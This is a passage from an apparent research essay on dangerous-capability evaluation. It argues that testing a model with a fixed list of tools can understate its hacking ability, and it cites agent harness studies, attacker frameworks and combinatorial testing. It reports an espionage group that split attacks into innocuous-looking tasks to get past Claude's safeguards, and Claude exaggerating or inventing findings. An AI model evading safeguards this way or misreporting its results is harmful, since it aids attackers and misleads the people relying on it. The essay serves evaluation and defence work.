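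The clearest hacking example comes from Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*. They studied commercial Windows programs whose source code is not public, so the agents had to work from machine code. In 40 cases, the agent had to prove that a suspected flaw was real by making the program crash. The team tested two widely used coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, with three toolkits:

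- With a decompiler and similar basic tools, both agents scored 0 out of 40.
- With an added harness for running and submitting their attempts, both scored 13.
- With the full toolkit, Claude Code scored 26 and Codex scored 22.

The zeros exaggerate the effect, because an agent that cannot run anything cannot demonstrate a crash, and a competent evaluator would have noticed the problem. The step from 13 to 26 is more informative, since Claude Code could already run its attempts and get feedback. It used only about 10% more tokens, so extra effort is unlikely to explain why its score doubled. The full toolkit included a decompiler that had already worked out where indirect calls led, so the model did not have to trace them itself. A list with the entry "decompiler" would not distinguish this version from the basic one. But the toolkit also supplied information about the target and extra debugging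 functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from designing the tools for a model.

Effects are smaller in experiments that change only how the tools are presented. Xu and colleagues kept the available information and actions as similar as they could and compared six designs over 11,700 runs on the same 65 software bugs. Each model's average success rate was about the same with all six designs. The main benefit was consistency. With a more structured set of commands, the chance that the weakest model would fix a bug in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, while the two stronger models gained less. An attacker usually needs only one success, so consistency matters less to an attacker than to a software business.

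The way a tool is presented still matters a great deal in some cases. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave models identical actions either as MCP tools or as typed commands. On simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with the MCP tools and 56.7% with the commands. On simulated shopping, it did better with the MCP tools, scoring 64.4 with them and 59.5 with the commands. Most of the other differences were much smaller. *MyPCBench* (2026) found that giving a weak model an extra command-line tool could make it perform worse, because the model mixed up the formats of its two tools and produced invalid commands.

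Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the newest toolkit gives the highest score. The largest gains came from tools that gave the agent something it had lacked, such as a way to run its work or information it would otherwise have had to reconstruct. New tools that only repackage existing functions are less likely to disprove a claim that a model lacks a capability, at least for stronger models.

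### Tools for mathematics and science

*AutoformBench* (2026) tested models on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Over three runs each with all their tools, one model solved 36 to 38 of 72 problems and another solved 43 to 44. Removing either the interactive session for trying out code or Loogle, a search engine for Lean's library, made little difference. Removing the build tool, which compiles the work and returns any errors, lowered the scores more. When the two models could only read and write files, each solved one problem.

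Replacing the whole harness had less effect. Opus 5 solved 211 of 341 problems in the benchmark's standard harness and 218 in Claude Code, although it solved 33 of the problems in only one of the two. These results fit the pattern in hacking, where feedback on the model's work mattered more than the style of the interface.

The results may not apply to laboratory science. Lean can check a finished proof quickly and with certainty, whereas a chemist may wait days for a result that is still ambiguous. Biological design programs can score a candidate molecule quickly, but the score is a prediction and may be wrong. Automatic checking should therefore help less in these fields than in mathematics, and least where the agent needs physical experiments.

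One of Shi and colleagues' tests was a text simulation of simple science experiments, in which switching between the two interfaces changed scores by at most 6.1 points across six models. Both interfaces offered the same actions, so the test did not measure what a new instrument would add. Neither this simulation nor the Lean benchmark measures the effect of chemistry software, biological design models or laboratory robots, so they cannot establish how much such tools would help a model that Anthropic has judged to fall short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

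### Whether better models explain the gains

Developers can reply that AI agents have improved since 2024 mainly because the models are better. If strong models can operate existing tools, versions designed for AI add little, and a list based on the tools human specialists use is a fairer test than it used to be.

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested Gemini models on tasks such as navigating a simulated building and picking out objects in a video. The models worked either through a screen, with mouse and keyboard, or through text commands. Scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the screen was better on two. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite earlier work in which the gap between the two interfaces narrowed with successive generations of Claude. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a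 better interface improved consistency less for their strongest models than for their weakest one.

Aggarwal and Welleck wrote new software for each set of tasks, sometimes including specialist image models. With that software, a single agent design placed first, second, third and sixth in four research competitions. They did not run the agent without it, so how much it contributed is unknown. The model still relied on what the software could do, even though the format of the interface no longer mattered much.

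The software-analysis tasks allow a more direct comparison, because the experiment combined four harnesses with four models. With the general coding agent, switching from the weakest model to the strongest raised success from 9% to 63%. Keeping the weakest model but switching to the best harness raised it almost as much, from 9% to 54%. The better harness also raised the strongest model's success from 63% to 94%, a smaller gain (31 points against 45) that still eliminated most of the remaining failures.

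Lee and colleagues likewise found that both the model and its tools mattered. With the full toolkit in the team's own harness, success rates ranged from 12.5% for the weakest of six models to 67.5% for the strongest, Opus 4.6, which had scored zero in Claude Code with the basic tools. In some settings, better models also gain more from tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) let models write their own tools while fixing software bugs, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 had the largest proportional gains.

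The reply also explains only why the models of 2026 do better than those of 2024. An inability claim is about one model, which stays the same while the tools around it change, so the claim depends on how much new tools could improve that model's performance during the deployment window. A developer could support the claim by showing that further improvements to the toolkit had stopped raising the model's score. Opus 4.6's score was still rising in the Windows tests, where the last change of toolkit doubled its number of successes.

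## Tools that attackers build and keep to themselves

If an attacker builds a tool and tells nobody about it, evaluators can't add it to their next test as they could a published tool they had missed.

### How an attacker's toolkit differs from a tester's

Evaluators want a result that holds for the model in general, so they need tools that work on a whole set of practice tasks. An attacker may care about only one organisation, and can build tools for its software and staff even if those tools would be useless anywhere else. The attacker can also keep adjusting the tools until something works, whereas evaluators can't practise on the real target.

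Attackers may also have information that evaluators could never get. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006. The group stole guest records from hotels and combined them with data from the guests' own devices to choose further targets. Evaluators who copied every program the group used would still lack those records.

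Attackers have good reason to keep their tools secret, because defenders can learn to recognise a tool once they have seen it. One attacker, GTG-20006, used AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Evaluators who obtained a copy might have found it out of date within days.

The template by Goemans and colleagues includes two defeaters of this kind. The first is that people may not disclose their improvements to a model's performance. Evaluators can follow leaderboards, code-sharing sites and new research papers, but these show only what people choose to publish. The second is that an attacker may have better data, such as a state's secret database of software flaws. A model usually learns more from better examples, so evaluators who fine-tune it on public data may end up with a less capable model than the state would.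 To address both, the template suggests a conservative capability threshold, which a later section examines.

The second defeater is most serious when attackers have the model's weights and can fine-tune it. Attackers who can reach the model only through a company's service have less freedom, but they can still put private data into a prompt or let the model search a private database. Securing the weights therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Goemans and colleagues also point out that governments keep some attack methods secret, and they suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. That could help with methods those authorities know about, but they may not know about a hostile state's newest tools.

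### An experiment with a purpose-built toolkit

Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on a toolkit that its owner is hiding, but they can build their own and measure how much it helps. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incalmo* for attacks that move from computer to computer through a network until they reach something valuable. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 computers each, and modelled some of them on real breaches, including the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The attacker's goal was to steal important files on 10 of the networks and take full control of important machines on the other 30.

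The team first looked at why existing systems failed. The best of them gave a model a command line and a prompt that the team had written with an expert from a leading AI company. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the resulting commands had nothing to do with the goal, and the models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Long outputs also piled up in the model's working memory, which probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

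In Incalmo, the team's own harness, the model does the planning and conventional software does most of the remaining work. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or searching a computer for useful information. Prewritten programs then work out the detailed commands and run them. Other programs record what the model has found so far and which routes might be open, so the model can look them up later. The harness is about 8,000 lines of code and relies heavily on existing security software.

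The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 with both setups. Each setup had five trials of up to 75 minutes on every network. The table gives the number of networks, out of 40, on which each setup reached a given result.

| Result | Expert prompt and command line | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one key asset in any of the five trials | 3 | 37 |
| At least one key asset in every trial | 0 | 28 |
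| At least half of the key assets across the five trials | 0 | 21 |
| All of the key assets across the five trials | 0 | 9 |

The usual summary, 37 successes against 3, uses the most lenient of these measures, but Incalmo does far better on all of them. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees. At $15 each, the novice in the running example could make 66 attempts for $1,000.

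The harness mattered more than model size. Singer and colleagues tried Incalmo with ten models from three companies on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine. Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with the expert prompt succeeded on two. When the team replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. The effect was smaller when the team removed only the models' access to the stored information and suggested routes, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

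Even a careful developer might well have concluded that Sonnet 4 could not carry out this kind of attack, because the model succeeded on 7.5% of the networks with the expert prompt, the best existing setup that Singer and colleagues tested. A list of standard security tools would have included much of the software that Incalmo runs, but not the code that connects this software to the model. Evaluators can now test with that code because Singer and colleagues have published it, but a criminal group with the same idea would have had no reason to publish theirs.

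It's less clear how much of the danger comes from the model, because Incalmo's programs do much of the skilled work. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five tasks as well as plan them, it failed on all three networks where the team tried this. One of Incalmo's programs also suggests possible routes through the network, so a simple script that followed those suggestions might have succeeded on some networks without any model. The team did not test such a script. It did test an established attack program that uses no language model and is separate from Incalmo, and that program failed on the ten networks. The experiment shows that a new harness can greatly raise the success rate, but it doesn't measure the uplift from Sonnet 4.

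The results also don't show what would happen on a defended network. Nobody was watching the simulated networks for suspicious activity or trying to block the attack, and every flaw in them was already publicly known. A failed trial had no consequences, but on a real network one clumsy attempt might alert the security staff and end the attack. A developer who claims inability only against hardened, well-monitored targets could accept everything in the table and still maintain that claim.

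### Frameworks in real attacks

Real attacks provide some evidence about live networks, though without a controlled comparison. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group built a framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, assigned them to several copies of Claude, and tracked progress. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

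The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. That is a much lower success rate than Incalmo's, although the targets were different and nobody outside the group knows how hard it tried on each one. Claude also frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

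Anthropic found that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The group's custom work went into connecting these tools to Claude and coordinating them, much as in Incalmo.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The espionage group scored 100 but had used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to how its framework chained the techniques together. This is plausible, but Anthropic designed the score itself, and the group also had more resources than most attackers, so a single case can't show how much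 the framework contributed.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and had found that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the group's harness. GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, had an unusually large amount of custom software, including its own malware, a platform for phishing (tricking people with fake messages and websites) and a console for managing stolen accounts. It still used some open-source software, and none of its activity involved Anthropic's strongest models.

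Google's cases involved less custom work. CyberInsider reported that, according to Google's threat researchers, one criminal took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and predefined instructions for agents. Google also examined Xanthorox, an underground toolkit that its sellers advertise as a custom AI for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware reported that it was actually several open-source products connected to commercial models. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* gave companies advice on dealing with intruders who used ARTEX and similar agent frameworks designed for penetration testing.

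In most of these cases, evaluators could have obtained nearly all of the parts, but to reproduce the toolkit they would also have had to work out how the attackers combined them. The cases are not a representative sample, because companies can describe only the attackers they catch. Anthropic, for example, can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with a model they run on their own computers. The most secretive attackers are probably under-represented, and they are the most likely to have unusual tools.

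### The EU's matching rule

The EU's Code of Practice tries to address this problem without listing tools. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk they are assessing, and match how people are likely to use the model, for instance by giving it an equivalent harness and tools.

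This rule is better than a fixed list because the standard rises as attackers improve, without anyone having to amend the Code, and is higher for a state than for a novice. It also covers skill, fine-tuning and computing time, so evaluators could not comply by using 20 listed tools badly, as they could with a list.

Evaluators also don't need the same tools as an attacker, because the rule concerns ability. If a group had secretly built something like Incalmo, evaluators could match it by building an equally good harness. Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo after studying how earlier systems failed, and evaluators can do the same kind of work. The rule can therefore cover some tools evaluators have never seen.

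It's hard for one team to match the best of many attackers. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most tests, while attackers can keep working throughout the deployment window. Suppose 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding a design that the evaluators missed. There is then a 63% chance that at least one group will find it.

It is also hard to tell whether a developer has complied. Under the Code, developers should consider how people already use similar models, but only through integrations the developers know about. The requirement to match misuse actors has no such limit, so, read literally, it covers abilities that developers may be unable to observe. In practice, developers will probably match the attackers they know about. A regulator that can't see private tools either will find it difficult to prove that this was not enough.

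*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares the rule with what eight AI developers reported about their own testing. The reported measures include flexible limits on how much text a model could process or produce, and results based on five attempts at a task. These details are useful, but they don't settle the matter, because a reader would also need to know what the relevant attackers can do.

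Developers can sometimes see private toolkits in use. Anthropic discovered both espionage groups' frameworks because the groups ran them on Claude. A developer that discovers a framework this way has an advantage over outside evaluators because it can build a similar one and test its next model with it. But it learns about the framework only after attackers have started using it, and it may learn nothing about attackers who run a downloaded model. The matching rule is therefore easier to follow for models available only through the developer's service than for models with published weights.

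### Whether novices can get such tools

A developer whose claim concerns only novices can object that most of this is irrelevant. State-backed groups can build elaborate frameworks, but a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks probably can't. Goemans and colleagues partly agree, saying that limited elicitation may be enough when the concern is less sophisticated attackers. If the objection is right, private tools are a problem for claims about states and professional criminals, but not for the claim in the running example.

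Novices don't have to build their own tools. They can download Incalmo or another public framework, or pay for something like Xanthorox. But evaluators can get the same toolkits, so if novices use only what is publicly available, a careful and up-to-date list could cover most of their tools on the day of the test. The developer would still have to worry about tools that people release later.

Code written by AI is a bigger problem for the objection. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. A tool that a model writes for one user is private, even if that user could not have written it alone. So when evaluators estimate what a novice can build, they have to include what the novice can build with the model they are testing or any other model the novice can use.

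The same study suggests that technical skill is becoming less of a barrier. The correlation between an attacker's skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components. In the second half of the year, more attackers with low or moderate skill used models during live operations as well as for preparation. The share of all accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

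Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only banned accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, so the data may leave out novices who failed and gave up. Leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is. The score also reflects how worrying an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded.

Anthropic's September cases include low-resource attackers who did succeed. One was a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys (the codes that give paying customers access to a model) and kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks that a year earlier, this would have required many skilled people. The case also casts doubt on the $1,000 budget in the running example, because the owner of a stolen key pays for the computing time.

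The objection is partly right. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to notice when Claude's reports were false, and a novice might not be able to. Novices may also struggle to choose a suitable target or to recover when a tool fails in an unexpected way. So a developer can reasonably assume that a novice will get less out of a given toolkit than a professional would. But a developer that tested its model with only a basic harness can't assume that novices will have only a basic harness too.

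## Why testing tools one at a time misses what they do together

Even a list of every program an attacker uses would not show how the attacker combines them. If evaluators test the tools separately, each one can look harmless even though two of them are harmful together.

### Two tools that are useless alone

Suppose a model that accepts only text has to report what is said in a recording, in a rare language it can't read. One tool turns speech into text, and another translates written text into English. The model can't read the transcript without the translation tool, which in turn needs the transcript as input. The model might fail every time with either tool alone and succeed almost every time with both. Tools like these are complements, because together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Testing them separately would accurately measure the model's performance with each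 tool, but would lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model can't do the task.

The Windows experiment by Lee and colleagues may be a real case of tools that help only in combination. The agents made no progress with a decompiler until they could also run their attempts. Running attempts may have been just as useless without the decompiler, but the experiment didn't test that with any of its three toolkits.

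### How many combinations 20 tools allow

The 20 tools in the running example form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An evaluator can include or leave out each tool, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible toolkits, counting the empty one. Order can matter too. An agent that makes five tool calls, with repeats allowed, has 20^5 = 3.2 million possible sequences. This count ignores the different inputs a tool can take and any tools the agent writes for itself.

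Most of these combinations are pointless, and an expert could quickly discard them. But experts can misjudge what helps a model, as the Linux tests by Pu and colleagues showed with the debugger.

### What repeated failure shows

Success depends partly on chance, so evaluators have to run each toolkit many times. Kaur's calculation for prompts also applies to runs. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 independent failures in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 60 straight failures put the rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success.

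This limit applies only to that toolkit, task, prompt and harness. Testing every triple of tools 60 times would take 1,140 × 60 = 68,400 runs per task. At $15 a run, the most that any of Incalmo's successful attacks cost in model fees, those runs would cost about $1 million. A large developer could pay that for one task, but probably not for hundreds of tasks and every new model. Testing all 1,048,576 toolkits would take about 63 million runs per task and cost more than $900 million.

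Testing more triples doesn't increase the number of runs that each one needs. A triple with a 5% success rate would have only a 4.6% chance of failing all 60 of its runs, so if every run of every triple fails, that is evidence that no triple has a success rate as high as 5%. But 5% is a weak limit, because at that rate the novice would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in the 66 attempts that $1,000 would pay for, assuming failed attempts had no consequences.

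### How software testers reduce the number of tests

Software testers have the same problem with settings. A control panel with 34 on/off switches has about 17 billion possible settings, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. Testers use a covering array, which is a set of tests in which any t factors (here, switches) take every combination of values at least once. With three switches, four tests cover every on/off combination of every pair. One test has all the switches off, and each of the other three turns on a different pair.

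Covering arrays can be surprisingly small because each test covers many combinations at once. For a fixed t, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*). For the panel, 33 tests cover every setting of any three switches, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

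Evaluators could treat each of the 20 tools as a switch that is on when the tool is available. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proved that 18 is the smallest number of tests that covers every on-off combination of any three of 20 switches. At 60 runs per test, evaluators would need 1,080 runs, costing about $16,000, instead of 68,400.

Covering triples is enough only if few faults depend on four or more factors. NIST counted how many factors it took to trigger known failures in several kinds of software. The table from Kuhn and colleagues gives the cumulative share of failures.

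| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No failure in the data needed more than six factors, though Kuhn and colleagues say the data are not conclusive. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* nevertheless describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", while warning that it can't guarantee finding every defect. If dangerous toolkits followed the same pattern, a few thousand runs per task would reveal most of them.

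### Why the pattern may not hold for agents

An unlucky combination of two or three settings can be enough to make a program fail, but an attack may need many tools because it succeeds only if every necessary stage goes right. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 47 tasks in simulated everyday software such as messaging and shopping apps. The hardest tasks required more than 30 different tools and more than 60 tool calls. A covering array for triples could easily include no toolkit with all the tools such a task needs.

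Attacking a well-defended target is also likely to require combinations of more tools, because its defenders have usually removed the simple flaws. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that as developers fix software faults, the remaining ones may depend on more factors. In their data, only 17% of failures in network security software already in use came from a single factor.

A software tester also sets every factor, whereas an evaluator can only make tools available. The agent decides which ones to use, how often and in what order, so a test can include the right three tools without the agent ever combining them. Kuhn and colleagues have a version of the method for ordered events, in which 22 tests put any three of 20 events in every possible order and 134 tests do the same for any four. Testers used it to test connecting devices to a laptop in different orders. But in these tests each event happens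 once, in an order fixed in advance. An agent chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one, so fixing the order would remove the ability evaluators want to measure.

The target may also react. A network's defenders might block the attacker after the first scan or change a password halfway through, so the result depends on their choices as well as on the tools. Evaluators can add such responses to the array as extra factors, but only if they think of them.

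Some evidence suggests that agents behave more like ordinary software than these arguments imply. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-checking. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and questions that required combining facts from several documents. Adding up the parts' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores, and including effects for pairs made predictions worse. But the experiment counted all tools as a single part, so it doesn't show how individual tools combine. A formula can also predict most scores well and still miss the one combination that makes an attack possible.

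### Giving the agent every tool at once

Evaluators could avoid choosing combinations by giving the agent all 20 tools and letting it search for a combination that works. If the agent were an ideal user, able to ignore any tools it didn't need, it would succeed at least as often with the full list as with any part of it. Sixty failures with the full list would then put the 5% limit on all 1,048,576 toolkits.

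Some models come close to this ideal. *ToolDreamer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 performed consistently at choosing the right tool as irrelevant ones were added to the list, from 10 tools up to 128, the most that the model's interface accepted. Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools until the list contained more than 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected.

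Shortening the list hurt these two newer models much more. When a search program showed them only the 30 tools that best matched the request, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55% to 13%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 42% to 11%. Li and colleagues think the search missed tools that were necessary but did not look relevant. Sending a message, for example, could require first lifting a block on the contact. The search program judged each tool separately, so it missed those that mattered only in combination. Letting the models search again as they worked raised their success rates to 37% and 26%, respectively.

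### When more tools make a model worse

Other measurements show that real models fall short of the ideal user. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) summarises earlier work in which performance dropped by 7% to 85% with between 49 and 741 tools. In another benchmark, with 527 tools, about half of agents' failures came from errors in finding the right tool. In *HumanMCP* (2026), the accuracy of three small models in picking the right tool fell by about 10 percentage points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%.

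More capable models can have trouble with much shorter lists. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the length of the list varied with the request and was usually shorter. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in those with seven, though the scenarios with more tools may have been harder in other ways. The score fell more as the number of turns increased, from 82.3 for one turn to 51.2 for seven.

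Similar tools are especially easy to confuse. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. It gives the example of two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, either of which can keep a search from returning the other. An evaluator who adds five decompilers to be thorough could cause the same problem.

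Long tool lists also use up tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the descriptions of 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request. In *ComplexMCP*, the descriptions of more than 300 tools took only about 30,000 tokens, but the harness sent them again at every step, so they used about 360,000 tokens in an average task. Providers charge less for repeated text, but in an evaluation with a fixed token limit, the descriptions would still leave the agent fewer tokens for the task.

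A model can perform worse with a few tools than with none. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested four models on long series of document edits. With tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models damaged the documents an average of 6% more than without tools, and used two to five times as many input tokens. The harness was basic, and a better one might have reversed the result.

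The best toolkit may therefore lie somewhere between a single tool and the full set. On school mathematics problems, Liu found that the small Llama model scored 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five harness parts, and 43% with just tools, structured reasoning and self-checking. Evaluators who tried only the first two setups would have recorded about half the model's best score. On the document questions, all the configurations tested with the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 scored within a quarter of a point of each other. Current models are stronger still, so long lists of tools probably distract them less, but a developer would have to measure this for its own model.

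Evaluators can combine the two approaches without adding tests. Swapping "on" and "off" for any tool throughout a covering array preserves its coverage, so they can make one of the 18 tests include all 20 tools. The other 17 then show whether the model does better with fewer. Clearer tool descriptions also help. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) reports that rewritten descriptions led to a 29% smaller drop in performance when as many as 150 extra tools were present.

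Evaluators should also check which tools the agent used. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that connects models to real tool servers, some of the weaker systems often called no tools. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 19% of the tasks in *ComplexMCP*, and Li and colleagues observed that it often gave up after errors it could have recovered from. Suppose an agent has the transcriber and the translator but never uses them together in 60 runs. Those runs suggest that it rarely finds the combination without help, but an attacker who already knows the combination can put it in the prompt.

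## Whether an agent that can build its own tools needs a list

An agent with a command line can also do without the listed tools. If it has a programming language and an internet connection, it can download published tools or write new ones. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so in a sense it already contains every software tool on any current or future list. This is the most serious objection to the argument against fixed lists, because it would make a complete list unnecessary.

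Call this general-purpose setup g. If an agent could get any software tool instantly and for free, its success rate with g would be at least as high as with any software toolkit t:

s(g) ≥ s(t).

Evaluators could then test a model with g alone. If the model failed, it would also fail with every software toolkit, so the premise that test results don't limit what a model would do with other tools would be false for software.

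### What plain agents have achieved

The best-known evidence comes from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high school level. In 2023, its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of 81 in Google DeepMind's tests, and EnIGMA, a harness with specially designed interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported that a much simpler agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%. The agent typed commands and ran Python, wrote out its reasoning before each action, made one plan along the way, and had five attempts at each exercise. The main result used OpenAI's o1-preview for the plan and GPT-4o for everything else. With GPT-4o alone, the agent solved 79, or 92%, after what Petrov and Volkov describe as five weeks of elicitation.

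The 92% and the earlier 40%, which people often compare, come from different models and different sets of exercises. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 exercises, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. They ran GPT-4o in a harness close to the original one, where it solved 43 of the 85 in up to ten attempts. The same model therefore went from 43 to 79 with half as many attempts. Some answers may have been in the training data, since an agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different exercise, but that would have helped in both harnesses.

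This result shows that a model can do very well without elaborate tools, which is only part of the objection. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the extra software they had installed, the agent still solved 78 exercises. But the original harness also had a command line, and evaluators who relied on that harness in 2023 would have greatly underestimated what such models could do. The improvement came from people reworking the harness, not from an agent noticing what it lacked and building it.

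More recent models need less of this help. The SWE-bench project has a version of its bug-fixing test, SWE-bench Verified, that gives models only a command line and a simple loop. The harness, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 70.6% of the bugs with it. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same harness, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI above 96%. A specialist toolkit could add at most a few points to scores this high. The bugs have been public for years, though, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data.

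Agents can also write tools while they work. *Live-SWE-agent* starts with only a command line and asks the model after every step whether a new tool would help. In one case, the model needed to read library catalogue records stored in an unusual format to understand a bug, so it wrote a program to display them. On a sample of 50 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without this feature and 76% with it, writing about three tools per bug. The gain was smaller on the full set of 500, from 70.6% to 75.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, the model solved 45.8% with its own tools, compared with 43.6% for a harness with handmade editing tools and nearly 7,000 lines of code. The difference is about 16 problems out of 731 and could be chance, but the result suggests that the handmade tools had no large advantage.

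Simple setups have also produced strong hacking results. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software using "an agentic harness with minimal human steering", and often turned them into working exploits. It also solved all 35 Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. In a 2025 competition, an off-the-shelf coding agent had already solved as many challenges as the best custom one. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but this result is harder to count as evidence because OpenAI's announcements don't describe the harness.

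### What an agent can build within a test's budget

The inequality above assumes that tools cost nothing. In a real test, the agent has to realise that it needs a tool, get a working version, and have enough time and tokens left to use it. Suppose it manages this for toolkit t in a fraction p of its runs. Its success rate with the general-purpose setup is then at least p × s(t), which gives

s(t) ≤ s(g) / p.

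If 60 straight failures have put s(g) below 5% and the agent gets the toolkit working in half its runs, its success rate with that toolkit is below 10%. If it gets the toolkit working in only one run in 50, the upper limit is 250%, so the failures don't rule out any success rate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a command line when it failed on most of the Incalmo networks. It could in principle have written the Incalmo harness itself, but it didn't.

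*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can build whole programs. Nine models were given a finished program and its manual, without the source code, and asked to write a new program that behaved the same way. The 200 programs ranged from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Each run was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model fully reproduced any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the checks on only 3% of the programs.

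This standard is stricter than an attacker's, because an attacker may need only one of a program's functions and can copy published code. The models are also no longer the newest. But they don't seem to have stopped because the budget ran out. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program and GPT-5.4 averaged 16, so most runs ended long before the limit. Evaluators who give an agent a large budget may therefore still learn little about what it could build if someone made it keep going.

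In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on ProgramBench. The teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Most of the benefit came from having the extra agents explore the original program before any agent wrote code. A team that divided up only this stage did as well as one that divided up all the work, at half the cost. A test with a single agent can therefore miss tools that the same model would build for an attacker who has a larger budget or spends it better.

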